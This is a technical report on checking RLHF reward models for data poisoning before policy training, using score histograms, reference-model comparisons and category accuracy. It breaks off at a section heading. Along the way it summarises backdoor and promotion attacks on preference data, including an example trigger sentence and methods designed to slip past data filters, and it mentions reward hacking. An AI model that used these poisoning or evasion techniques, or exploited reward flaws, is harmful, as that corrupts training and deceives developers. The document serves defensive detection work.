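# Checking a reward model for poisoning with score distributions and category results before reinforcement learning

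## What a reward model's score means and how poisoning changes it

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score, which estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers train the reward model on judgements from people, or from another AI system, about which responses are better. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

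Developers often get those judgements from crowdworkers or public datasets and cannot always verify where each one came from. An attacker can poison the data by inserting altered examples. The reward model then learns to give high scores to what the attacker wanted, and the policy can learn to produce it.

A checker can look for poisoning in the reward model itself, before the policy starts learning from it. The checker runs the suspect reward model (the candidate model) and one trusted to be free of the poison (the reference model) on the same fixed set of prompts and responses (the scored set). The checker then compares the overall distribution of scores, looks for narrow content that the candidate scores unusually high, and compares accuracy in each category. All three checks depend on what a score means, and a score means less than its numerical precision suggests.

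### From preference pairs to scores

The judgements come as preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x and two responses, one that the annotator preferred (chosen) and one that the annotator passed over (rejected). Nobody writes down a number, so training has to find numbers that fit the choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model for this, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

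P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of zero means a coin toss. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices likely, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(margin)

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.4 and the rejected one 0.2. The margin is 1.2, the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of about 0.77, and the loss is about 0.26. If an attacker swaps the labels, the margin becomes −1.2, the probability falls to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.46. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus that probability, which is 0.77 for the swapped pair and 0.23 for the original. The swapped pair contradicts what the model has already learned, so it affects training more than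 three times as strongly as the original, at least until the model fits it.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula assumes every response has a fixed true value. It also assumes that each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values before comparing them, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. They note that annotators typically compare any given response with another only once, so a score is mostly a prediction based on similar text. This makes reward models useful on new responses, but it also lets a few hundred poisoned pairs affect the scores of text that the attacker never wrote.

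### What shifting and stretching the scores does

Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the margins on that prompt, the loss, or the clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test pairs on which the chosen response scores higher. Preference data therefore cannot determine the constant added to a prompt's scores, and two clean reward models may well have different constants for the same prompt.

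In theory the constant makes no difference to the policy either. RLHF usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. The best possible policy under that objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

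π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model and y is a response to the prompt x. Adding a constant to the score of every response to x multiplies every weight on the right by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

Multiplying the scores does change the optimal policy. Doubling every score, for example, leaves every ranking and accuracy figure unchanged but moves the optimum, because r/β doubles too. If the starting model writes the two responses above equally often, and their scores differ by 1.2, the best policy with β = 1 writes the higher-scoring one 77% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 92%, as does halving β with the original scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies.

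A gap between the two models' average raw scores means nothing by itself, so a checker should standardise the scores before comparing them. Standardising hides differences in spread, which affect training, so the checker should also record the raw spread.

The constant can also produce false leads. If the candidate scores every response to prompts about a certain company two points higher than the reference model does, it may only have a different constant for those prompts. It is more worrying if the candidate raises the scores of responses that praise the company relative to other responses to the same prompt. To distinguish these cases, the scored set needs several responses to each prompt.

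### Four kinds of poisoning

Some attacks reverse the reward model's preferences only when a trigger, a string or property that the attacker picked, appears in the prompt. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such attacks from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. One poisoned copy adds "I need an honest answer, no games." to a prompt about why many people won't take the COVID-19 vaccine, and swaps the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model trained on enough such pairs reverses its preferences when the prompt contains that sentence. It can still be as accurate on ordinary pairs as it would be without the poisoning. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* with up to 10% of the training data poisoned.

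Other attacks promote something, such as a brand, a politician or an opinion. Best-of-Venom (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) is one example, and half of the preference-poisoning benchmark *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is another. For that half, GPT-4o-mini lightly rewrote chosen responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the rewritten responses were used to poison 3% of HH-RLHF. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes its experiment as a trigger attack, but it belongs here too. The experiment put a fixed word or sentence into the response and labelled that response as preferred, for 1% of the training set. Because the string is in the response, the string itself gains score, and a scored set that happened to contain it could expose it.

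An attacker may instead want to degrade one area. In the other half of their benchmark, Fu and colleagues pick a single quality, such as truthfulness or honesty, and swap pairs so that the response that is worse on that quality becomes the chosen one. They favour pairs whose responses are close in overall quality, because those swaps are harder to spot. SAFER, by Li and colleagues (2025), took a similar approach to target safety.

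Poisoning can also create a general tilt, which makes the reward model favour some property of responses on any topic. The standard example is length. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which flipped labels led language models to write longer but irrelevant responses. A tilt towards length is hard to interpret as evidence of poisoning, because reward models also learn it from clean data. Lamparth and colleagues call it a recurring example of what goes wrong in ordinary preference learning. A reference model may therefore have the same tilt.

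The table shows how each kind of poisoning should change the three statistics. These expectations are based on the training loss and the attacker's aim, and still need to be tested on reward models.

| Kind of poisoning | Histogram of scores | Outliers against the reference model | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that reverses preferences | No visible change unless the scored set contains the trigger | None without the trigger | No change |
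| Promotion of an entity or opinion | Hardly any change, perhaps a small bump at the high end | A cluster of responses that share the promoted content | Hardly any change, since few benchmark pairs turn on the entity |
| Degradation of one area | Little change overall; smaller or negative margins within the area | Bad responses from that area with raised scores | A drop in the matching category, with the others steady |
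| General tilt, such as towards length | A change in shape or spread that follows the property | Many mild outliers, few extreme ones | Small drops in several categories, mostly where the better response is the shorter one |

Attackers can also combine these methods. Fu and colleagues added a trigger, the harmless-looking question "What do you think?", to both of their attacks. Without the trigger, the content-injection models generally stayed within 2% of clean ones. The trigger row of the table therefore applies to a promotion attack like this.

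The size of the effect is also hard to predict. The same recipe raised the rate of mentions, averaged over the four entities, by under 1 percentage point in the language model Yi-1.5-9b and by about 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Those figures come from direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. They indicate how effective the poisoning was, but not how it would affect a reward model's scores.

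### Where the checks sit and what they need

The developer runs the checks after training the reward model and before training the policy against it. Scoring a few thousand responses takes little compute compared with a reinforcement learning run. Another reason to check first is that a slight skew in the reward model may grow during reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues, who poisoned reward models for image generators, argue that this happens because each update strengthens the preference a little more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to also track score distributions and suspiciously high rewards during reinforcement learning, to detect reward hacking, where the policy finds and exploits flaws in the reward model.

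Testing a reward model directly is better than waiting to see how the policy turns out, because a poisoned reward model can look harmless in one pipeline and preserve someone else's backdoor in another. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the reward model alone had a success rate near zero, even with 5% of the preference pairs flipped. Poisoning only the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, also failed, because training against a clean reward model removed the visible effect. Poisoning both stages worked on the larger models they tried, but not on the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B.

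All three comparisons need only scoring access, which lets the checker submit text and read its score. A checker who also has the weights can do more, such as inspect the network's internal activations. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 poisoned language models, assumes the checker has the weights but no training data, either because the attacker deleted the poisoned examples or because the model came from a public repository. A reward model's training data may be unavailable for the same reasons.

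A checker should read the training data where it is available, but a dataset can look clean and still be poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, and none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped it. One defence, an AI judge that was told exactly how the attack worked, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. After training on the samples that judge did not flag, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 80% when samples were deleted at random instead.

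Draganov and colleagues used instruction tuning on datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples and did not test reinforcement learning, so how far their result carries over to preference pairs is uncertain. Preference data can have a similar problem, though. Duan and colleagues alter an image so that it looks normal to people while its internal features match those of the attacker's concept, and pair it with a plainly worse image. An honest annotator picks the altered image, so the label is correct and checking for mislabelled pairs will not reveal the poisoning.

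Training on verifiable rewards uses a rule to decide whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests, so it has no learned reward model to check and is outside the scope of this report. It can still be attacked through its data, as *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows. Whether there is a reward model to check depends on where the reward comes from, and you can't tell that from the algorithm's name. Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO, a popular method that compares several responses to the same prompt, as doing without a learned reward model, whereas Lamparth and colleagues run GRPO with one.

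### How much direct evidence there is

A few preprint searches found no study that applies histogram or category checks to both clean and poisoned reward models and reports how often the checks detect poisoning and how often they raise false alarms. A wider search might find one.

Duan and colleagues argue that poisoned pairs can get past the existing safeguards on preference data, but they give no detection rates. Annotation platforms test workers on questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each worker, and the altered images are constructed to get past this check. Developers filter pairs by preference margin, text quality and diversity, and the poisoned pairs are designed to have a large margin and clean content. These arguments concern individual training pairs of images. Judging a whole reward model is a different task, and perhaps an easier one, because the checker can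 pool evidence over many responses.

Attack papers print reward histograms, but usually for purposes other than checking the reward model for poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues plot a clean reward model's scores for the finished policy's responses, which reveals harm in the policy but only after it has been trained. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a policy that produces biased responses, which the reward model then favours. It samples 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and tests whether the high-scoring and low-scoring halves form separate clusters. They did for the tampering policy but not for a baseline. This test also examines a policy's output, and the difference is judged from a plot.

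Detection is much more accurate with access to a reward model's internals. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined a publicly released reward model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. A small classifier trained on those features distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with 92.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 54.3% for the same classifier trained on the raw activations. But the training examples included the trigger, and someone checking an unknown reward model would not have such examples.

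Work on poisoned language models gives indirect, mixed evidence about category checks. *SilentCall* (2026) compared backdoored agents with a harmlessly fine-tuned model on four safety and factuality benchmarks, much as a category check would. On TruthfulQA the poisoned 8B model scored within 0.3 points of the harmless one, and on XSTest the poisoned models scored higher. The one sizeable gap was on BBQ, but it could be random variation between training runs, because the experiment included only one harmless model. A category check on a reward model will have the same problem if it uses only one reference model.

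*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports better results with narrow content. It compares a suspect model's activations with those of a reference fine-tune, one group of content at a time. In a model trained to exploit its reward, the group about disclosing automated grading criteria ranked first, almost nine standard deviations from the values for harmless models. However, the candidate pool included the relevant group, which a checker's fixed scored set may not.

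## Choosing a trusted reference model and the responses to score

Poison can make the candidate's scores differ from the reference model's, but so can different data, a longer training run or a different base model (the pretrained language model that a reward model starts from). A reference model trained in nearly the same way as the candidate leaves fewer of these other explanations, but it is also more likely to have learned from the same poisoned data. Poison that shifts both models' scores equally won't show up in the comparison, for example if both add two points to responses that praise a certain company.

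### Where a reference model can come from

The easiest option is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the reward model saved before the suspect data was added. It should be a finished earlier version. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a copy saved halfway through the candidate's own training run has already been trained on about half of the poisoned data.

An earlier checkpoint can also differ from the candidate just because it had less training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, saved a copy every 1,000 steps while training reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs. They then used the copies to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Between step 1,000 and step 9,578, "choice" rose in the ranking of the model built on Google's Gemma, while "neighbors"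 and "volunteers" fell. A checker comparing those two copies could mistake the change for an attempt to promote individualism. The gap between models with different bases stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, so a late checkpoint is a safer reference than an early one. But it will still be poisoned if the attack began before anyone suspected it, for instance if the same annotators had already been working for months.

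The developer can instead retrain the reward model on a subset of pairs whose origin and labels someone has checked. This keeps the base model and settings the same, but the data is smaller and has a different mix of topics. Even a small cut can change category results. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark RewardBench, which reduced their dataset from about 80,000 pairs to 77,000, and retrained with the same hyperparameters. Accuracy in the safety category rose by 2.1 points for their 8B model, and accuracy on hard chat questions fell by 1.5 points for their 27B model. Nobody suspected the removed pairs of being poisoned. Some of the change may also be random variation between training runs.

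Vetting can miss poison, as it did with the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried. Vetting with an older reward model is particularly risky. Liu and colleagues kept only the adversarial safety pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, which improved safety scores with little loss in performance elsewhere. If the earlier version had been poisoned, this filter would have kept pairs consistent with the poison and discarded pairs that contradicted it.

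If the developer suspects one vendor or dataset, they can train a reference model without it. Its scores will differ from the original model's because of any poison in that source, but also because of everything useful the source taught. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which compared public preference datasets in 2025, gives an idea of how much sources differ. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.8 on the benchmark RM-Bench, and one trained on 55,000 human votes from LM Arena scored 55.6. On a test of predicting human preferences, the UltraFeedback model scored lower, at 64.4 against 67.1. Each of those models learned from a single dataset, so leaving one source out of many should have a smaller effect. The developer can estimate that effect by training another model that instead leaves out an unsuspected source of similar size.

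Leaving out a source doesn't help if its contents are also in the remaining data. UltraFeedback, for example, circulates in two versions, which *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) treats as one family in some of its analyses because they share an origin. Sources can also share an annotator. ArmoRM, itself a public reward model, labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the original Skywork collection, and these pairs are spread over four datasets. Removing any one of the four would leave ArmoRM's preferences in the other three. Liu and colleagues found a likely bias in those preferences, since ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8B Llama model above those from 70B models.

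A public reward model from another developer needs no training, and an attacker who got in through the candidate's annotators probably didn't tamper with it, but it differs from the candidate in almost every other respect. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the "greatest thing" question. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. Even two releases of Skywork's 27B model had averages of −30.4 and −9.3, and the variance of the first was about twelve times that of the second.

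Standardising the scores removes those differences in average and spread, but not differences in ranking. In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two base models, using identical data and settings. The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and Qwen-based models still differed from both after that much training. A checker could mistake such a difference for an attack that promotes an opinion.

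Public models are also not fully independent of one another. Liu and colleagues point out that many models on RewardBench's leaderboard were trained on the same few public datasets, so one poisoned dataset could affect both the candidate and a public reference.

A public model has the advantage that it can start from a different base model than the candidate. An earlier checkpoint and both kinds of retrained model normally start from the candidate's own base, so they would share any poison in it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether such poison survives later training by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data of language models. With one trigger and a 4B model, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts in 92.0% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after direct preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rarer trigger,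 the success rate was only 10% to 14%. Those experiments used language models, so it is unclear how much of the poison would survive when the base is trained into a reward model.

For most developers, the best main reference is probably a model retrained with the candidate's exact recipe, but without the suspect data source if there is one, or on vetted data otherwise. A public model with a different base is a useful second reference, mainly for looking for poison that the candidate's base model might have introduced.

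### What "trusted" requires

A trusted reference model can have faults, as long as it is free of the poison the checker is looking for. To establish that it is free of that poison, the developer needs to know who wrote the responses in each training pair, who or what labelled them, and when they arrived. The developer also needs to know where the base model's weights came from and who has been able to change the reference model's files since training.

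The reference model should have the same architecture and training recipe as the candidate, because a change of recipe alone can look like an attack on one area. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a cross-entropy loss on the same data and base model, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 95.8% to 74.9%. Hard chat fell by about four points and reasoning by 1.6, while safety rose by two points. A checker who didn't know about the different loss might conclude that someone had sabotaged the chat data.

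Finally, the developer needs to check that the reference model hasn't changed since training. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, works well for this because in practice any edit to the file changes the hash. The developer should compute the hash when training ends, store it where people with access to the model can't alter it, and compute it again before scoring. The hash should cover the weights, the configuration files, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. A matching hash shows only that the files haven't changed since the developer recorded it, so it can't detect poisoning that happened during training.

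### Why several reference models are better than one

When the candidate disagrees with a single reference model, the checker can't tell whether the candidate or the reference is unusual, or how much two clean models would disagree anyway. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that a policy trained to score well on one reward model often doesn't score better on another trained on the same data. Some disagreement between clean models is therefore normal, and the checker can measure it by using several reference models.

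Averaging the references also reduces noise, though only up to a point. Suppose that each clean model's standardised score for a response is a shared value plus independent random variation with standard deviation s. The difference between the candidate and the average of k references then has this standard deviation:

s · √(1 + 1/k)

It is 1.41s with one reference and 1.12s with four, about 21% lower. More references can't bring it below s, because the candidate's own variation remains.

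In practice, the variation isn't fully independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward model ensembles generalised better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Even in the better ensembles, all members shared some errors. Four retrained copies of one base model may therefore agree closely and still all be wrong or poisoned. Three copies with different seeds and one model with a different base would be a better use of the same budget.

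### Building the scored set

The scored set needs held-out preference pairs, which none of the models trained on. If the candidate trained on a pair and the reference model didn't, the candidate may have a larger margin on it simply because it memorised the answer. Pairs from public benchmarks may also appear in training data. Liu and colleagues found 5,402 prompts matching RewardBench's test set in the first version of their dataset, and 15,349 in Preference 700K, a larger public collection.

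*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* uses a workable procedure. It converts all prompts to lower case, standardizes their spacing and character encoding, and then drops every test pair whose prompt also appears in the other data. This removed 2,245 of 24,806 pairs.

Held-out pairs from the suspect source need new labels from someone outside that source, because the attacker may have poisoned these pairs too. A poisoned candidate would then agree with the false labels and appear more accurate than a clean reference model.

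The scored set also needs responses sampled from the policy that the developer is about to train, because the reward model will score that policy's text throughout reinforcement learning. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that responses unlike the training data reduced a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. The model, a small public one that judged summaries, was right on 72.3% of English pairs. Machine-translating the prompts into French, Spanish or German reduced its accuracy to 70.3%. Translating the responses instead reduced it to 65.7% and left the model more overconfident.

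Newer work covers more realistic changes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites a finding that implicit reward models, which derive scores from a language model's probabilities, lose up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that policies often failed to improve when the reward model had a different starting model from the policy, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

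*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 steps of reinforcement learning with Qwen3-1.7B. This suggests that responses from other models can sometimes work, but that task had an answer key and most preference data doesn't, so sampling from the actual policy is still safer. The checker should sample from the checkpoint that reinforcement learning will start from, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The policy will later write text unlike these samples, and no fixed set of samples can rule out faults in how the reward model scores that text, as a later section explains.

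Ordinary pairs and samples rarely mention any particular company or politician, so the checker has to add text about likely targets. For a named entity, one practical method is to take an ordinary response and write a version that praises the entity, one that criticises it and one that praises a comparable entity. If the entity is Tesla, the third version might praise Ford. All the versions should answer the same prompt, so that the prompt's arbitrary constant cancels out when their scores are compared.

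The comparable entity is there because reward models can give names and groups strange scores even without an attack. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that public reward models gave very low scores to references to some minority groups, including "homosexuals" and "Black people". They suggest this is a side effect of harmlessness training, because such words appear more often in rejected responses. The checker should choose the topics before seeing any scores and keep part of the list private, since an attacker who knew the list could avoid it.

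### Keeping the text, template and authors the same

Both models must score the same text in the same chat template, which is the fixed wording and special markers that software puts around a prompt and response before a model reads them. If one model gets an extra system message, or a shorter length limit cuts off the end of the responses it scores, the score difference will reflect differences in the input as well as in the training.

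Small changes in formatting can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct maths answer in RewardBench had its final result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong answers gave theirs under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Across typos, paraphrases, added quotation marks and other changes, the accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat. Some of the changes were deliberately adversarial, so accidental differences will usually do less harm.

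If the models share a tokenizer, the checker can save the token sequences each received and confirm that they match. A public reference model may require its own template, and the candidate's template would give it unfamiliar input. In that case, the checker should keep the prompt and response text identical and use the public model's scores only as supporting evidence.

Scores can also depend on who wrote the responses. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that scores from a small public reward model, with no extra training, could often distinguish GPT-4's text from human writing. On a set of creative writing, a randomly chosen GPT-4 text outscored a randomly chosen human one 92.8% of the time (the AUROC). The average AUROC over three datasets was 79.0%.

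If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 92.8% corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 standard deviations. Replacing a tenth of the human responses with GPT-4 responses would then raise the average score by about 0.2 standard deviations, even if the reward model were not poisoned. A checker could easily see such a shift when comparing the candidate's scores on new policy samples with a saved histogram of the reference model's scores on older, human-written text.

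Scoring the same responses with both models removes most of this problem, but the score gap between machine-written and human-written text may still differ from one clean model to another. In Lee and colleagues' plots, a 7B Gemma reward model separated the two kinds of text better than a 2B one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also found that a single reward model's margins were spread more widely on some preference datasets than on others. The checker should therefore record the author and source of each response and keep the mix of authors and sources fixed.

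### An illustrative case

The following sections use one invented case to show how sensitive each check is. All its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Prompts in the scored set | 5,000 |
| Responses to each prompt | 4, so 20,000 in total |
| Responses with the target content, whose score the attacker wants to raise | 200 (1%), each to a different prompt |
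| Effect of the poison on those 200 responses | Scores rise by 2 standard deviations |
| Difference between two clean models on a response | Averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 |

The unit throughout is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the whole scored set. The checker standardises each model's scores separately and then subtracts:

standardised score = (score − model's average) / model's standard deviation

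score difference = candidate's standardised score − reference model's standardised score

If the reference model gives a target response a standardised score of 0.4, the poisoned candidate should give it about 2.4, plus or minus ordinary variation of around 0.5. This estimate ignores the poison's slight effect on the candidate's average and spread.

A standard deviation of 0.5 for the difference implies that the two clean models' scores have a correlation of 0.875, which seems more plausible for a reference model with a matching recipe than for a public one. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 1, and the poison would be harder to see. The assumed effect of the poison is also large, about the same as the estimated gap between GPT-4's creative writing and human writing.

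The 1% figure depends on the checker guessing roughly what the attacker would target. A scored set built only from ordinary pairs might contain no target content.

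## Comparing the whole distribution of scores

The broadest of the three checks compares all of the candidate's scores with all of the reference model's, ignoring which response got which score. The checker doesn't need to know which responses to examine. However, poisoning that affects only a small share of the scored responses hardly changes the overall distribution, and two clean models can easily differ by more.

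### Running the comparison

1. Score every response with both models, using the same numerical precision, and save the raw scores.
2. Record each model's raw average and standard deviation, then standardise the scores. Make a second version in which the scores are also centred within each prompt, as explained below.
3. Plot both histograms with the same bin edges and a logarithmic vertical axis.
4. Draw a quantile-quantile plot of one model's scores against the other's.
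5. Compare the averages and spreads where the scale allows it, then the skewness and the highest and lowest percentiles. Count how many of the candidate's scores lie above the reference model's 99.9th percentile.
6. Compare the two models' margins on the held-out preference pairs.
7. Calculate a distance between the two distributions and test whether chance could explain it.

Numerical precision limits how finely a reward model can separate responses. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues list the lowest scores from a 2B Gemma reward model as −9.25, −9.312, −9.375 and so on, in steps of about 0.06. Such steps are typical of a 16-bit number format and get larger further from zero. A model that adds a large negative constant to its scores may therefore give many responses exactly the same score.

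The logarithmic axis makes the tails readable. With 20,000 normally distributed scores and bars 0.1 standard deviations wide, the tallest bar holds about 800 responses, while only 20 responses in total fall above the 99.9th percentile.

A quantile-quantile (Q–Q) plot shows the tails better still. The checker sorts each model's scores and plots the candidate's lowest against the reference model's lowest, the second lowest against the second lowest, and so on. If the standardised distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal. If poison has raised some responses to very high scores, the upper end bends above it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a version that compares one model's scores for a prompt with a normal distribution. They plot the i-th lowest of n standardised scores against this value, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability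 into the matching normal quantile:

q_i = Φ⁻¹((i − ½) / n)

This version needs no reference model. It describes the shape of the scores but can't show whether poison caused it.

The upper tail deserves the most attention because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards it. Aouad and colleagues conclude from their experiments that optimising against a reward model is much like using noisy preference data to choose the best of many random draws.

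The checker divides each margin by the model's own standard deviation, then compares the averages, the lowest percentiles and the share of margins below zero. Constants added to every score for a given prompt cancel in this comparison.

### What standardising and centring remove

Standardising over the whole set puts both models' scores on the same scale. It also gives each model's scores an average of exactly zero and a standard deviation of exactly one, so those two statistics can no longer be used to compare the models.

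To compare averages across models, the checker needs a common scale. One option is to calculate each model's average and standard deviation on ordinary held-out responses only, then use them to standardise all the scores, including those for the added text about likely targets. The scores for that text then don't affect the scale. A poison that also changes the scores of ordinary responses, for example by favouring longer ones, would still distort the scale.

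How much the raw spread affects training depends on the training code. Lamparth and colleagues point out that developers using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, often "whiten" rewards by subtracting each batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the only difference between two models is that one's scores are twice as far apart, whitening cancels it.

The spread of scores can also affect how quickly a policy learns. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a policy better if it gives that policy's responses very similar scores.

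Centring works on one prompt at a time:

centred score = score − average score of all responses to the same prompt

It removes the prompt's constant, along with any shift that poison adds equally to every response to that prompt. Losing such a shift matters little, because it cancels in the formula for the best possible policy. The shift can still do some harm in practice, since large differences between prompts increase the standard deviation that whitening divides by, which shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt.

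Centring also reduces the effect of poison on a single response. If poison adds 2 points to one of four responses, the prompt's average rises by 0.5, so after centring the poisoned response is 1.5 points higher and the other three are 0.5 lower. With k responses, a shift of δ on one of them shrinks to δ(1 − 1/k), so a 2-point shift becomes 1 point with two responses and 1.75 with eight. If all the responses contain the target content, the shift disappears, which is one more reason to include versions without that content.

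Even so, centring can make the poison easier to see. If half the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts, and each prompt has four responses, centring removes that half and a quarter of the rest, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.61. The remaining shift of 1.5 is about 2.4 times the new standard deviation. If prompts don't differ at all, the standard deviation falls only to 0.87, and the shift is about 1.7 times that.

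Comparing both centred and uncentred scores is therefore useful. A difference that appears only in the uncentred scores probably comes from prompt constants. Lamparth and colleagues use the same contrast to measure how strongly scores depend on a feature such as length. If a strong dependence disappears after centring, it comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't exploit. For example, difficult prompts may draw longer responses.

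### The shapes of clean distributions

Scores from clean reward models are often far from normally distributed, so an odd-looking histogram isn't evidence of poisoning. *RewardBench* (2024), which recorded scores from dozens of models on the same inputs, notes that reward models trained as classifiers should in theory produce scores close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, but usually don't. Models trained with direct preference optimisation produced large negative scores, because they add up log-probabilities over the whole response. Longer responses add more terms, so such a model would be a poor reference for an ordinary reward model.

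A reward model's scores for responses to a single prompt can have two peaks. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), which proposes a way of sampling better responses without further training, found this with all three reward models it used. One example shows a Tülu 3 reward model's scores for 1,024 responses to each of nine school maths problems. The paper suggests that the Bradley-Terry loss may push preferred and rejected responses into separate clusters. A simpler explanation for the maths problems is that some answers were right and others wrong.

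*BEACON* (2025), which studies when to stop sampling responses, supports this explanation. It pooled a Nemotron reward model's scores over many questions and found that correct and incorrect responses each had a roughly normal distribution, with different averages and spreads. The distributions for individual questions could look quite different.

The shape of the distribution depends on the text being scored as well as the model. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is positive when the long tail is on the high side. All ten public models in the study by Christian and colleagues had positive skewness, from 0.07 to 1.76, when they scored every token as a one-word answer. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 full responses to each of four prompts with a 70B reward model, and found negative skewness for all four, from −0.75 to −0.22. A likely reason is that most random tokens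 are bad answers and a few are good, whereas most responses from a capable language model are decent and a few fail.

Unfamiliar text can also widen the distribution. The survey on reasoning describes a test by Lou and colleagues in which a reward model judged multiplications of large random numbers, which its training data was unlikely to contain. The model's scores varied much more than on familiar data.

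Clean models can have differently shaped score distributions even on the same text. The two releases of Skywork's 27B model had skewness of 0.88 and 0.07 on identical tokens.

### Two measures of distance

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For every possible cutoff x, the checker works out the share of the candidate's scores at or below x, written F_C(x), and the same share for the reference model, F_R(x). The distance is the biggest difference found at any cutoff:

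D = max over x of |F_C(x) − F_R(x)|

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. When both models score the same number of responses n, the checker sorts both lists and averages the gaps between matching positions:

W = (1/n) · Σ |c_(i) − r_(i)|

Here c_(i) and r_(i) are the i-th lowest scores from the candidate and the reference model.

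Suppose the reference model's scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the candidate's are 0, 1, 2 and 9. One score in four has moved, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, D, is 0.25. That score moved 6 points, so the Wasserstein distance, W, is 6/4, or 1.5. If the last score were 90 instead of 9, D would still be 0.25, but W would be 21.75. D depends mainly on how many responses the poison affects, while W also depends on how far it moves their scores.

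### Why a little poison barely changes the distribution

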